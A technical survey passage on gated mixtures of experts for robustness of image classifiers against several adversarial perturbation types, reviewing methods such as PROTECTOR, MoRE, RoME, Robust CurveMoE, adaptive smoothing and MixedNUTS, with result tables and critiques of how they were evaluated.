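*Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness* (Maini, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduces PROTECTOR, in which one network classifies the type of perturbation in an input and then sends the input to a classifier adversarially trained for that type. The routing is hard, and the gate can be trained on labelled examples because the trainer generates the adversarial examples and knows which attack produced each one. In most mixtures, the g
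ate has no such labels and learns how to divide inputs among the experts from the final loss.

The design depends on two theoretical claims. One is that adversarial examples of different types follow different distributions, so a classifier can tell them apart. Maini, Chen and colleagues prove this for a toy task and support it with experiments on several norms and on common corruptions. The claim is plausible for photographs because an l-infinity attack typically looks like faint grain over the whole image, an l1 attack looks like scattered specks, and neither resembles an unaltered photograph of another class.

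The claim cannot hold for every task, though, because on Tramèr and Boneh's task a gate can do no better than guess which attack it faces. The separability proof must assume a different task, or attackers who do not reproduce each other's effects so exactly. Separability also depends on whether the attacker knows about the gate, since only an attacker who does has a reason to hide the grain or the specks.

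Maini, Chen and colleagues also claim that the second attacker faces a trade-off between fooling the gate and fooling the expert behind it. Suppose the l-infinity expert gives the right class a lead of 4 on some image and the l1 expert gives it a lead of 2. A full-strength l-infinity attack can reduce either lead by 3.5, which is enough to fool the l1 expert but not the l-infinity expert. However, the gate will choose the l1 expert only if the perturbation looks like an l1 attack. If this disguise uses half the pixels, the attack on the expert has roughly half its strength and reduces the lead by only 1.75, so it fails. If the disguise uses 30% of the pixels, the reduction is 2.45 and the attack succeeds.

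How well the trade-off protects the system therefore depends on how much the attacker must give up to disguise the attack from the gate. If the gate has not been adversarially trained, the attacker probably gives up almost nothing and then faces an expert trained for the wrong attack. The system needs a robust gate as well as robust experts for the trade-off to protect it.

Some confusion between attack types is harmless. Changing 250 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 each gives an l-infinity norm of 0.03, an l2 norm of 0.47 and an l1 norm of 7.5. This perturbation is within all three budgets of Maini, Wong and Kolter, so it has no single type, and each of the three experts has trained against a budget that contains it. Errors matter when the perturbation lies outside the chosen expert's budget. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) analyses a related case in a statistical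 model, where a perturbation resembling another expert's inputs causes the gate to choose that expert. It concludes that specialised experts do very well when routing is correct and can do harm when it fails.

Attacks that mix perturbation types are also difficult to handle. An attacker could use half the l-infinity budget on every pixel and half the l1 budget on a few. Tramèr and Boneh prove that mixing norms does not help against a linear classifier. If a full attack of one kind lowers the classifier's margin by $a$ and a full attack of the other kind lowers it by $b$, a mixture with share $\beta$ lowers it by $\beta a+(1-\beta)b$, which never exceeds the larger of $a$ and $b$. Their CIFAR-10 networks behaved similarly. But the proof extends only to models that are close to linear within the budget, and a hard gate makes the system's output jump at every boundary between experts. Combining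 l-infinity noise with a rotation is stronger than either alone, even against linear classifiers.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, PROTECTOR beat earlier single-model defences by over 5% against the union of l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks. Maini, Chen and colleagues also report large gains when the attacks include spatial and colour changes. PROTECTOR's lead over single-model defences is worthwhile if the attacks on the complete pipeline were strong, but hard gates are easy to test badly. In the experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues described earlier, the choice of attack changed the measured accuracy by almost 50 points, and a far smaller error would cancel PROTECTOR's lead.

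Gated batch normalisation applies the same idea within one network. Batch normalisation subtracts the average of each internal feature over a batch and divides by its standard deviation. *Towards Defending Multiple $\ell_p$-norm Bounded Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (2020) reports that perturbations of different norms change these statistics in different ways. The method keeps a separate normalisation branch for each type of perturbation, and a small gate network selects which to use. If a feature has a mean of 1 under l1 attacks and 3 under l-infinity attacks, a shared average of 2 leaves it off centre by 1 in both cases, while separate averages centre it in both. But if the gate picks the wrong branch, the feature is off centre by 2, which is worse than with the shared average. The branches are much smaller than whole experts, but the system still depends on recognising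 the attack, as PROTECTOR does, so a fair test has to let the attacker choose a perturbation that misleads the gate.

### Mixture of Robust Experts

The Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE) of Xu and colleagues uses a softmax gate, the ResNet-18 described earlier, that learns weights to lower the mixture's loss rather than to identify the attack. The experts cover a wider range than PROTECTOR's original three norms. One is trained on clean images, and four are adversarially trained, at l2 budgets of 0.5 and 1.0 and l-infinity budgets of 6/255 and 8/255. The extended version adds experts for two densities of artificial fog and two levels of snow.

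Xu and colleagues train the gate and the experts' last layers by attacking the whole mixture with different attacks in turn. Over many batches, this lowers the average loss across attacks, as AVG does. Unlike MAX and MSD, the procedure doesn't pick out the worst attack for each image.

They then compared the five-expert version with single ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, using budgets of 1.0 for l2 and 8/255 for l-infinity. They attacked the models with PGD, with DeepFool, which uses gradients to search for the nearest decision boundary, and with RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted class. Each specialist in this table is a single network trained against one norm.

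| Accuracy (%) | l2 specialist | l-infinity specialist | MAX | AVG | MSD | MoRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.73 | 81.28 | 69.96 | 71.87 | 76.21 | 81.75 |
| PGD, l2 | 47.97 | 35.57 | 44.13 | 43.21 | 43.92 | 48.75 |
| PGD, l-infinity | 39.29 | 48.01 | 42.43 | 40.30 | 42.83 | 41.95 |
| DeepFool, l2 | 56.40 | 46.00 | 50.80 | 49.50 | 51.20 | 52.50 |
| DeepFool, l-infinity | 53.40 | 54.80 | 49.50 | 49.00 | 50.20 | 50.60 |
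| RayS, l2 | 54.40 | 53.80 | 51.67 | 54.50 | 44.73 | 59.50 |
| RayS, l-infinity | 40.00 | 46.50 | 43.40 | 43.21 | 41.11 | 46.20 |

MoRE's clearest advantage is in clean accuracy, where it beats MSD by 5.5 points and MAX by almost 12. Under l2 PGD it does slightly better than the l2 specialist. Under l-infinity PGD it scores 6 points below the l-infinity specialist and slightly below MAX and MSD. The mixture contains an expert trained at exactly that budget, so the gate and the fine-tuning together lost some of that expert's robustness.

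The table gives accuracy under each attack separately but not union accuracy, so the main comparison remains open. If every image classified correctly under an attack is also classified correctly when clean, union accuracy under the two PGD attacks is at most the lower of the two accuracies. It can be as low as their sum minus the clean accuracy, when the attacks break entirely different images.

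| System | Lowest possible union of the two PGD attacks | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| MAX | 16.60% | 42.43% |
| MSD | 10.54% | 42.83% |
| MoRE | 8.95% | 41.95% |

The ranges overlap almost completely, so any of the three could be the most robust against an attacker who can choose the norm. MoRE might gain least from a union test, because its training did not concentrate on the worst attack for each image and its highest possible figure is the lowest of the three. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate defences across several attack types. Xu and colleagues did this, but they did not combine the results image by image.

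The tests are easier than they look, partly because they include no l1 attacks, although l1 and l-infinity are the norms that conflict most. The l2 specialist still has 39.29% accuracy under l-infinity PGD, so a gate that confuses these two norms loses less than 9 points, whereas the l-infinity network of Maini, Wong and Kolter dropped to 16.0% under l1 attacks. PGD also seems to have missed some weaknesses, since RayS lowered the l-infinity accuracy of the l-infinity specialist and MSD further than PGD did, without access to their gradients. MoRE also runs six ResNet-18s, including the gate, while each baseline runs one.

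### Fog and snow beside the attacks

The extended version of MoRE shows how much harder gating becomes when some experts have no adversarial robustness. Xu and colleagues compared it with MAX and AVG networks that also trained on fog and snow. They left out MSD, which is defined only for norms.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean expert | Fog specialist | Snow specialist | MAX | AVG | MoRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
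| Clean | 95.25 | 87.57 | 80.84 | 69.88 | 66.20 | 83.12 |
| PGD, l2 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 37.85 | 33.59 | 47.03 |
| PGD, l-infinity | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 37.40 | 31.04 | 40.86 |
| Fog | 40.34 | 88.44 | 61.51 | 60.75 | 59.43 | 65.21 |
| Snow | 32.07 | 48.56 | 82.69 | 53.04 | 49.60 | 61.97 |

MoRE is more accurate than both single networks on every row, and by 9 to 13 points under l2 PGD. Adding the weather experts lowered its accuracy by only 1 to 2 points under PGD, but from 50.60% to 45.50% under l-infinity DeepFool.

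MoRE does much worse than its own experts on fog, snow and clean images. The fog in this test uses fixed settings that nobody optimised against the model. A gate that recognised it and gave all the weight to the fog specialist would have reached 88.44%, but MoRE reached 65.21%. The shortfall is 21 points on snow and 12 on clean images. Xu and colleagues write that MoRE performs about as well as the specialists on all perturbation types, but their figures for fog and snow contradict this.

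Adversarial training of the gate is a likely cause. The clean, fog and snow experts have almost no accuracy under PGD, so if the gate gives the fog expert most of the weight whenever an image looks foggy, an attacker can make an image look slightly foggy to the gate and then fool the fog expert. Training on attacks against the whole mixture penalises this weighting, so the gate learns to keep substantial weight on the robust experts, which do badly in real fog (the l-infinity specialist has 16.83% accuracy there). If this explanation is right, the mixture gains robustness by making less use of the experts included for fog and snow. Recording the gate's weights on foggy images could test this, but Xu and colleagues report no such experiment.

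### Gates that route every attack alike

A gate can also fail to respond to the type of attack. Kim, Min and colleagues (2026), in *RoME*, trained an ordinary mixture of experts against attacks in several norms and found that the gates learned nearly identical routing patterns for all of them. The experts also tended to learn the same features, which were useful against every attack, and to overlook features specific to one, so such a mixture behaves like a single compromise model despite having the parameters of several specialists.

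The gate's gradient helps explain how this can happen. As the section on training showed, an expert's score rises when its responsibility for an example exceeds its current weight. If all experts handle l1 and l-infinity attacks about equally well, their responsibilities do not depend on the attack, and the gate receives no signal to weight the experts differently for each attack. The experts then see the same mix of attacks and stay alike. Adversarial training may make this worse because it favors internal features that change little under perturbation, and such features give the gate much less evidence for identifying the attack.

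*FaceMoE* (2026), which recognises faces in low-resolution images, reports a similar observation. Its gate distributes pieces of the image among three experts, and each expert's share stayed between 32.6% and 34.6% under FGSM, PGD and MIM. The paper presents this stability as a strength because the attacks did not disrupt the routing. Near-equal shares are weak evidence either way, since the gate could change which pieces it sends to each expert and still give each about a third. The three attacks are also similar, as all of them follow the gradient, so there may have been little difference for the gate to detect.

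RoME (for Robust Mixture of Low-Rank Experts) changes both the experts and the gate. All experts share one backbone network, and each adds a small correction to it. For a layer with weight matrix $W$, the corrected matrix of expert $i$ has the form

$$W_i=W+B_iA_i,$$

where $B_i$ is tall and narrow and $A_i$ short and wide, so that their product has low rank. If $W$ has 512 rows and 512 columns, it contains 262,144 numbers. A correction of rank 8 needs 8,192, or about 3% as many. The backbone can learn what is common to all attacks, which leaves the corrections free for what is specific to one. Saving parameters was also the aim of *Parameter-Saving Adversarial Training* (2023), which used hypernetworks (networks that generate the parameters of other networks) to produce a specialised model for each perturbation type before aggregating them.

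RoME's gate uses both local and global features. Local features help it detect a change to a few pixels, which would disappear in an average over the whole image, while global features help it detect faint noise spread across the image. Training also includes a loss term that pushes the gate to use the experts differently for different attacks, a signal that ordinary training lacks.

Kim and colleagues report that RoME has higher union robustness and clean accuracy than the best earlier methods for training against several perturbations, and that it is more robust to attacks not used in training. In their tests, its clean accuracy was 85.2% on ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, and about 66% on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000.

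A gate that responds to traces of an attack also gives attackers a reason to forge those traces. A strong test of such a gate therefore has to include an attack that tries to make it choose the wrong expert. The next system was tested against such an attack.

### Experts from a path between two models

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, obtain their experts from a curve that connects two trained networks. Researchers have found that one can often travel from the parameters of one trained network to those of another along a bent path on which the loss stays low. Zhang and Wang train one network against l1 attacks, with parameters $\theta_1$, and one against l-infinity attacks, with parameters $\theta_2$. They connect the two with

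$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2\,\theta_1+2t(1-t)\,\omega+t^2\,\theta_2 .$$

At $t=0$ this is the l1 network and at $t=1$ the l-infinity network. Halfway along, its parameters are a quarter of each network's plus half of $\omega$, a third set of parameters that determines how the path bends. For each batch in this phase, the trainer draws a random $t$, assembles the network at that point, attacks it with MSD and updates only $\omega$.

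Each point on the finished curve is a complete network, and robustness to each type of attack varies along the curve. On CIFAR-100, the hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, networks near the l1 end were best against l1 attacks and networks near the other end were best against l-infinity attacks. Robustness to l2 attacks peaked at two places in between, although neither endpoint had been trained against them. The curve therefore provides an l2 specialist without the need to train one from scratch.

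Training the curve takes a lot of computation, so Zhang and Wang update only 30% of the numbers in $\omega$, those with the largest squared gradients at the start. This reduced training time by 36% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on clean images and under each norm. Updating a random 30% instead lowered accuracy by more than four points on clean images and under both l2 and l-infinity attacks. Updating half of the numbers saved almost as much time as updating 30%, probably because most of the time goes into computing the attacks, which still requires passing through the whole network.

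They also prove that the loss after partial updating exceeds the loss after full updating by at most a constant times the squared length of the omitted changes. This supports freezing the parameters that full training would move least, but those aren't known before full training, and the starting gradient only roughly indicates which they are.

The experts are four networks from the curve: the most accurate on clean images and the most accurate against each of the three norms. Zhang and Wang rate each network by its lowest accuracy across the three norms and consider only those within 2 percentage points of the best rating. This limit is meant to exclude extreme specialists, which would be easy to fool if an attacker steered the gate towards them.

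The finished system has separate experts only in the three layers most sensitive to attacks and shares all other layers, rather than running four separate networks. Each of the three layers has its own gate, which picks one expert by hard routing. A final round of training adjusts the experts and gates to minimize a weighted sum of the clean loss and the MSD loss. Zhang and Wang also tried a load-balancing loss and a warm-up phase for the gates, but neither helped consistently.

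They tested the system with AutoAttack, using a wide convolutional network on CIFAR-100 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet-100. They compared it with MSD and with ERMC, an earlier method that selects a single network from such a curve.

| Dataset and method | Clean | l1 | l2 | l-infinity | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, MSD | 54.72% | 24.85% | 33.16% | 17.63% | 15.21% |
| CIFAR-100, ERMC | 55.65% | 17.42% | 35.90% | 18.32% | 15.86% |
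| CIFAR-100, Robust CurveMoE | 58.34% | 28.40% | 36.48% | 19.71% | 18.23% |
| ImageNet-100, MSD | 69.90% | 62.10% | 49.80% | 38.20% | 35.84% |
| ImageNet-100, ERMC | 67.22% | 42.18% | 50.68% | 40.46% | 37.52% |
| ImageNet-100, Robust CurveMoE | 73.58% | 67.62% | 54.34% | 41.96% | 39.65% |

The mixture leads in every column, and its union accuracy exceeds the best baseline's by 2.37 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 points on ImageNet-100. Unlike MoRE's results, these include true union accuracy. It is only slightly below the l-infinity accuracy, so the mixture correctly classifies nearly all the same images under the other attacks as it does under the l-infinity attack. A gate that recognised l1 and l2 attacks better would therefore add little to union accuracy, and further gains have to come mainly from l-infinity robustness.

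With experts in five layers instead of three, the union accuracy rose to 19.45% and 42.93%. Seven layers brought no further gain and more than doubled the training time on CIFAR-100. The gain from three layers to five suggests that extra capacity helps. Capacity may therefore also explain some of the lead over the single-network baselines, but there is no baseline of matching size to test this.

Zhang and Wang then designed an attack on the gate. It stays within the l-infinity budget and pursues two goals together, to make the gates select the l1 expert and to make that expert misclassify the image. They varied how far below the best rating a network could be and still become an expert:

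| Dataset and tolerance | Clean | AutoAttack, l-infinity | Attack through the l1 expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 2 points | 58.34% | 19.71% | 14.58% |
| CIFAR-100, 5 points | 61.28% | 21.45% | 9.96% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 points | 62.73% | 22.29% | 9.74% |
| ImageNet-100, 2 points | 73.58% | 41.96% | 38.18% |
| ImageNet-100, 5 points | 73.86% | 42.85% | 31.79% |
| ImageNet-100, 10 points | 73.84% | 47.53% | 15.67% |

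The loosest selection is the most robust on both datasets under AutoAttack, but it is the least robust under the attack through the l1 expert. On ImageNet-100, results under the two attacks differ by 32 points at the same budget. The shattered gradients of hard gates probably explain the gap, since more specialised experts raise the score under AutoAttack while making the model vulnerable to attacks that AutoAttack does not find. This is the clearest measurement so far of the danger of giving a gate very different experts, and it supports Zhang and Wang's decision to restrict the choice to 2 points.

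It also undercuts their main result. The targeted attack uses only perturbations that the l-infinity budget allows, so if its figures describe the complete system, as the attack's design suggests, the true union accuracy cannot exceed them. The limit on CIFAR-100 would be 14.58%, which is lower than both the reported 18.23% and the baselines' figures. On ImageNet-100 it would be 38.18%, so the lead over ERMC would be at most 0.66 points. The baselines have no gate to attack in this way, although a stronger attack might lower their figures too.

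The limit could be too high, because the attack targets only one of the four experts and balances its two goals the same way for every image. A full union test would run this attack against each expert under each norm, include the AutoAttack results, and count an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every attack.

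## Mixing an accurate model with a robust one

A gate with very different experts is less dangerous if a robust expert always keeps most of the weight. The simplest such mixture has two experts. One is a standard classifier $g$, which is accurate on clean images but almost defenceless under attack. The other is an adversarially trained classifier $h$, which is less accurate but robust. If $h$ has weight $\alpha$, the mixture gives class $c$ the probability

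$$F_c(x)=(1-\alpha)\,g_c(x)+\alpha\,h_c(x).$$

Bai and colleagues used this formula to build adaptive smoothing, the system whose gate is described in earlier sections. Zhang and colleagues later applied the formula to two complete mixtures of experts.

### A guarantee for fixed weights

With a fixed $\alpha$, the mixture can inherit robustness from $h$ whatever $g$ does. Suppose that $h$ gives the right class $y$ a probability at least $m$ higher than any other class, and that this holds at every point in the perturbation ball, the set of all inputs that the budget allows. For any other class $k$, the mixture's lead is

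$$F_y-F_k=(1-\alpha)(g_y-g_k)+\alpha(h_y-h_k)\;\ge\;-(1-\alpha)+\alpha m,$$

because $g_y-g_k$ can't be lower than −1. The right-hand side is positive when

$$m>\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

This is the earlier rule for the robust expert's weight, with the standard expert as wrong and as confident as it can be.

| Weight on $h$ | Largest pull from $g$ | Lead that $h$ needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
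| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

At $\alpha=0.75$, $h$ needs a lead of one third. At 0.5 or below there is no guarantee, since no lead can exceed 1. Bai and colleagues also show the bound is tight. If $h$'s lead falls below it anywhere in the ball, a classifier $g$ that puts all its probability on the rival class there would overturn the answer. The proof requires no assumptions about $g$, so one can replace $g$ with a more accurate model and keep the guarantee.

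To apply the result, one has to know how far $h$'s lead can fall. A Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how fast a probability can change as the input moves. If $h$ leads by $m$ on the clean image, its lead after a perturbation of length $r$ is at least $m-2Lr$, so the mixture's answer is safe as long as

$$r<\frac{m-(1-\alpha)/\alpha}{2L}.$$

With $m=0.8$, $L=1$ and $\alpha=0.75$, the safe radius is 0.23, compared with 0.40 for $h$ alone.

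Ordinary adversarial training doesn't provide such a constant, so Bai and colleagues estimated one using PGD. For a robust CIFAR-10 network and an l-infinity budget of 8/255, they found that a class probability changed by at most 0.125 on average. That figure averages over all ten classes, so the probability of the right class may fall much further, and PGD may miss the worst perturbation. For such networks, the formula explains why mixing can work but doesn't certify robustness.

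### Why the robust model's confidence matters

A high $\alpha$ preserves robustness, but $g$ must still be able to correct $h$'s mistakes on clean images. Both are possible at once only if $h$ is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Bai and colleagues measured the average gap between the two highest class probabilities for a pair of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10:

| Classifier and images | Accuracy | Gap when right | Gap when wrong |
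|---|---|---|---|
| $g$, clean | 95.28% | 0.982 | 0.698 |
| $h$, clean | 83.53% | 0.854 | 0.434 |
| $g$, 20-step PGD | 0.10% | 0.602 | 0.998 |
| $h$, 20-step PGD | 44.17% | 0.768 | 0.635 |

Suppose $g$ gets a clean image right and $h$ gets it wrong, with average gaps, and the right class is $h$'s second choice. The mixture is right if $0.982(1-\alpha)>0.434\alpha$, or $\alpha<0.69$. For an attacked image that $g$ gets wrong and $h$ gets right, with the right class as $g$'s second choice, the mixture is right if $0.768\alpha>0.998(1-\alpha)$, or $\alpha>0.57$. Any weight between 0.57 and 0.69 therefore classifies both images correctly. If $h$'s gap on the clean image were also 0.768, $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.561 for the clean image and above 0.565 for the attacked one, so no fixed weight would work for both.

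The measured accuracies are consistent with this explanation. As $\alpha$ passed 0.5, accuracy under an attack on the whole mixture rose from near zero to over 30%, about two thirds of what $h$ achieved alone. Above 0.5, clean accuracy declined only gradually.

Bai and colleagues also compared mixing with fixed weights to TRADES, a training method with a parameter that sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. TRADES requires training a new network for each setting of that parameter. They mixed the networks trained at the two extreme settings, and the mixtures had better combinations of clean and PGD accuracy than networks trained at settings in between.

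### An attack detector as the gate

A fixed weight is a compromise, since $g$ is better on clean images and $h$ is usually better on attacked ones. Bai and colleagues prove that some function $\alpha(x)$ makes the mixture right whenever either model is right, if the perturbation balls of differently labelled images don't overlap. The function is 0 where $g$ is right and 1 everywhere else, which makes it the perfect selector from earlier. The proof constructs it from the true labels, so it doesn't show how to learn one.

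Detecting attacks is a natural approximation. A detector is a classifier with two classes, clean and attacked, and one that does well against ordinary attacks is easy to train. Lapid and colleagues trained six on CIFAR-10 and on house numbers, and all were almost perfect on test sets of half clean and half PGD images. Such results are little evidence that a detector will work against an attacker who targets it too. Carlini and Wagner attacked a 2017 detector together with the classifier and brought its detection rate close to zero. Bai and colleagues later adapted their gate from that detector.

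Lapid and colleagues respond by leaving the classifier unchanged and fine-tuning the detector on examples made to fool both. Bai and colleagues similarly freeze $g$ and $h$ and train only the gate, using clean images and attacks whose objective includes a randomly weighted term for lowering $\alpha$. They also vary the perturbation budget and the number of steps so that the gate doesn't adapt to one attack strength.

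The gate's task differs from a detector's in two ways. First, failing to notice an attack does no harm when $g$ and $h$ are both right, because the weight doesn't matter then. Second, $g$ is the better choice for some attacked images, since perturbations designed to fool $h$ alone do little damage to $g$. When Bai and colleagues attacked mixtures with different fixed weights, $h$ was more accurate on the resulting images up to $\alpha=0.9967$, and $g$ was more accurate beyond that.

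The training loss combines two measures of error:

$$\ell=c_1\,\ell_{\text{CE}}+c_2\,\ell_{\text{BCE}}+c_3\,\ell_{\text{CE}}\,\ell_{\text{BCE}}.$$

Here $\ell_{\text{CE}}$ is the mixture's cross-entropy, and $\ell_{\text{BCE}}$ compares $\alpha(x)$ with a target of 0 or 1 that indicates which model to prefer. Cross-entropy alone can train the gate poorly because $h$ has already trained on the same images. One robust network had 93.01% accuracy under PGD on its training images but 45.55% on test images. Attacks therefore rarely fool $h$ during the gate's training, so cross-entropy provides little signal about when $g$ would be better. The binary loss avoids this problem but weights every image equally. The product term adds weight to images that the mixture gets wrong. Of the 12 settings that Bai and colleagues tried, the best was $c_1=0$, $c_2=1.5$ and $c_3=0.2$.

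### Attacks absent from training

Bai and colleagues trained three versions of the gate on increasingly strong attacks and tested each version against all of them. The weakest attack is PGD that follows the gradients of $g$ and $h$ but not the gate's. The next is PGD on the whole mixture. The third version trained on the two gradient attacks in AutoAttack that adjust their own step size, but not on FAB or Square Attack, which appear only in the test. The adaptive version of AutoAttack adds the goal of lowering $\alpha$. On CIFAR-100, the results were as follows:

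| Gate's training attack | Clean | PGD without gate gradient | PGD on whole mixture | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD without gate gradient | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.54% | 23.78% |
| PGD on whole mixture | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.37% | 26.17% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.94% | 32.80% |

The robust classifier $h$ alone had 69.17% clean accuracy, 40.86% under PGD and 36.98% under AutoAttack. The mixture with the first gate therefore seemed almost as robust as $h$ under the attack used to train that gate. Under AutoAttack, however, its accuracy dropped to 23.54%, over 13 points below $h$. The mixture with the third gate came within about 4 points of $h$ under AutoAttack and still raised clean accuracy by almost 12 points. A gate's robustness thus depends heavily on which attacks it is trained on, even when they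 all stay within the same l-infinity budget.

The extra goal of lowering $\alpha$ made little difference, probably because AutoAttack already follows the gradient through the gate. In the first row, accuracy was even slightly higher with this goal.

On CIFAR-10 the trade-off was less favourable. The mixture with the third gate had 91.51% clean accuracy and 42.78% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 84.92% and 53.09% for $h$ alone. It gained 6.6 points on clean images and lost 10.3 under attack.

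With stronger base models, adaptive smoothing reached 85.21% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 38.72% under AutoAttack, about ten points above its robust model $h$ on clean images and four points below it under attack. At these accuracies, the mixture classifies more images correctly than $h$ alone unless over 70% of inputs are adversarial. Square Attack, run after the gradient attacks, lowered accuracy by less than a further 0.2 points, which is evidence against obfuscated gradients.

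To measure how much of this comes from the gate, Bai and colleagues compared a gated mixture with a fixed-weight one, both tuned to 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under a PGD attack on the whole mixture, the fixed-weight mixture had 52.6% accuracy and the best gated one had 55.1%, or 55.7% after they adjusted how sharply the gate's output responds. But the gain depended on the loss, and the worst of the 12 gate settings reached only 52.8%. The choice of attack is a bigger concern, because a CIFAR-10 gate trained in the same way had 57.09% accuracy under this PGD attack but 40.02% under AutoAttack, which is stronger. The three-point gain under PGD could easily disappear under AutoAttack, and Bai and colleagues don't report how the gated and fixed-weight mixtures compare under that attack.

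### Why a learned weight needs a bound

The proof for fixed weights also works at a single input if $\alpha(x)$ replaces $\alpha$. To protect the whole ball, $h$ must lead by more than $(1-\alpha(x'))/\alpha(x')$ at every perturbed input $x'$, and the attacker can lower $\alpha$ as well as $h$'s lead. If the gate outputs 0.95 on a clean image, $h$ needs a lead of 0.05 there. If a perturbation lowers the gate's output to 0.6, the required lead rises to 0.67. The output of an unrestricted gate could fall to 0, which would leave $h$ with no influence.

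The simplest remedy is to keep the gate's output at or above $\alpha_{\min}$. The required lead then never exceeds $(1-\alpha_{\min})/\alpha_{\min}$, so the earlier guarantee holds with $\alpha_{\min}$ in place of $\alpha$. Bai and colleagues do this for their strongest models. On CIFAR-10, the gate ranges from 0.96 to 1, so a lead of about 0.04 is always enough. In two CIFAR-100 systems, it ranges from 0.84 to 0.99 and from 0.815 to 0.915, so leads of about 0.19 and 0.23, respectively, are enough. They apply the limits only after training, since an unrestricted gate exposes more of its weaknesses to the attacks used in training.

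Narrow limits also leave the gate little room to adjust the weights. With at least 96% of the weight on $h$, $g$ can correct a mistake only if $h$'s wrong answer has a small lead. Bai and colleagues found that scaling $h$'s outputs down and $g$'s up helps, since it shrinks $h$'s leads and lets $g$ change the prediction more often. But smaller leads also make it harder for $h$ to meet the condition for the guarantee.

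### Certified selection

Another remedy is to prove that the gate's decision can't change. Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, combine a large standard network $G$ with a smaller network $C$ whose robustness a verification method can prove. A selector $S(x)$, which is either 0 or 1, chooses between them:

$$F(x)=S(x)\,C(x)+\big(1-S(x)\big)\,G(x).$$

If $S$ provably stays at 1 and $C$ provably returns the right class throughout the perturbation ball, then $F$ is right everywhere in the ball. A proof for $C$ alone isn't enough, because an attacker could switch the selector and send the image to $G$. Images that the selector sends to $G$ have no guarantee.

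The selector can be a separate network, trained to predict which images $C$ can classify with a proof of robustness, or a rule that chooses $C$ when the entropy of its output is low. The documentation for *ACE*, eth-sri's code release for this system, recommends starting the selection network's training from a copy of the certified network. It advises against trying to certify $G$, which is typically much larger and is not trained for provable robustness.

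On CIFAR-10, Müller and colleagues reached 90.1% clean accuracy and 27.5% certified accuracy with an l-infinity budget of 2/255. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model provably classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Unlike accuracy under attack, it is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. The budget is also a quarter of the one used in the AutoAttack results above, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

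Exact proofs of this kind are too expensive for large networks. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, use randomized smoothing instead, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the top class has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other class at most $p_B$, the answer can't change within an l2 distance of

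$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Because the system estimates these probabilities from samples, the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

Horváth and colleagues smooth both the selector and the robust classifier, and the system's radius is the smaller of their two radii. Suppose $\sigma=0.5$. If the robust classifier returns one class with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.01, its radius is 1.16. If the selector chooses that classifier with probability 0.9, the selector's radius is 0.64, so the system is guaranteed only up to 0.64. When the selector's votes are too evenly split to settle the choice, the system abstains unless both classifiers give the same answer.

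They tested the system on ImageNet, with selection by entropy. A higher threshold sends more images to the robust classifier:

| Entropy threshold | Clean accuracy | Selection certified at radius 1 | Certified accuracy at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 83.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 31.8% | 28.2% |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 47.8% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 62.8% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 | 57.2% | 100.0% | 42.2% |

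At a threshold of 0.1, the system keeps two thirds of the robust classifier's certified accuracy, and its clean accuracy is only 3.4 points below the standard network's. Of the images whose selection is guaranteed at radius 1, almost nine in ten also have a certified correct answer. Low entropy is therefore a good sign that the robust classifier is reliable. Using entropy worked better than a separate selection network in this system, but worse in the earlier system with exact proofs.

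### MixedNUTS

If the robust model's confidence is a good guide, a mixture may not need a trained gate. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) keeps $\alpha$ fixed and instead changes how confident each model is. It replaces $g$'s probabilities with 1 for its top class and 0 for the rest. This removes $g$'s harmful tendency to be more confident in its mistakes under attack than in its correct answers on clean images.

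For $h$, they try to widen the difference between confident and hesitant predictions. They first standardise its logits $z$ for each image to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which the formula writes as $\mathrm{LN}(z)$. Then they compute

$$u=\mathrm{GELU}\big(\mathrm{LN}(z)+c\big),\qquad z'=s\,|u|^{p}\,\mathrm{sgn}(u),$$

and apply a softmax to $z'$. GELU is a smooth function that barely changes large positive values and moves negative ones close to zero. The power $p$ then enlarges high values relative to low ones. These steps almost never change $h$'s own answer.

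A simplified version, with $c=0$, $s=1$, $p=3$ and negative values set to exactly zero, shows the effect:

| Logits | Lead before | Standardised logits | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 0.95 | 1.41, −0.71, −0.71 | 0.84 |
| 4, 3, −7 | 0.46 | 0.81, 0.60, −1.41 | 0.11 |

The clear prediction keeps most of its margin over the second-highest class, while the close prediction keeps only a quarter of its margin. Robust models' mistakes are often close predictions, so $g$ can now override more of them.

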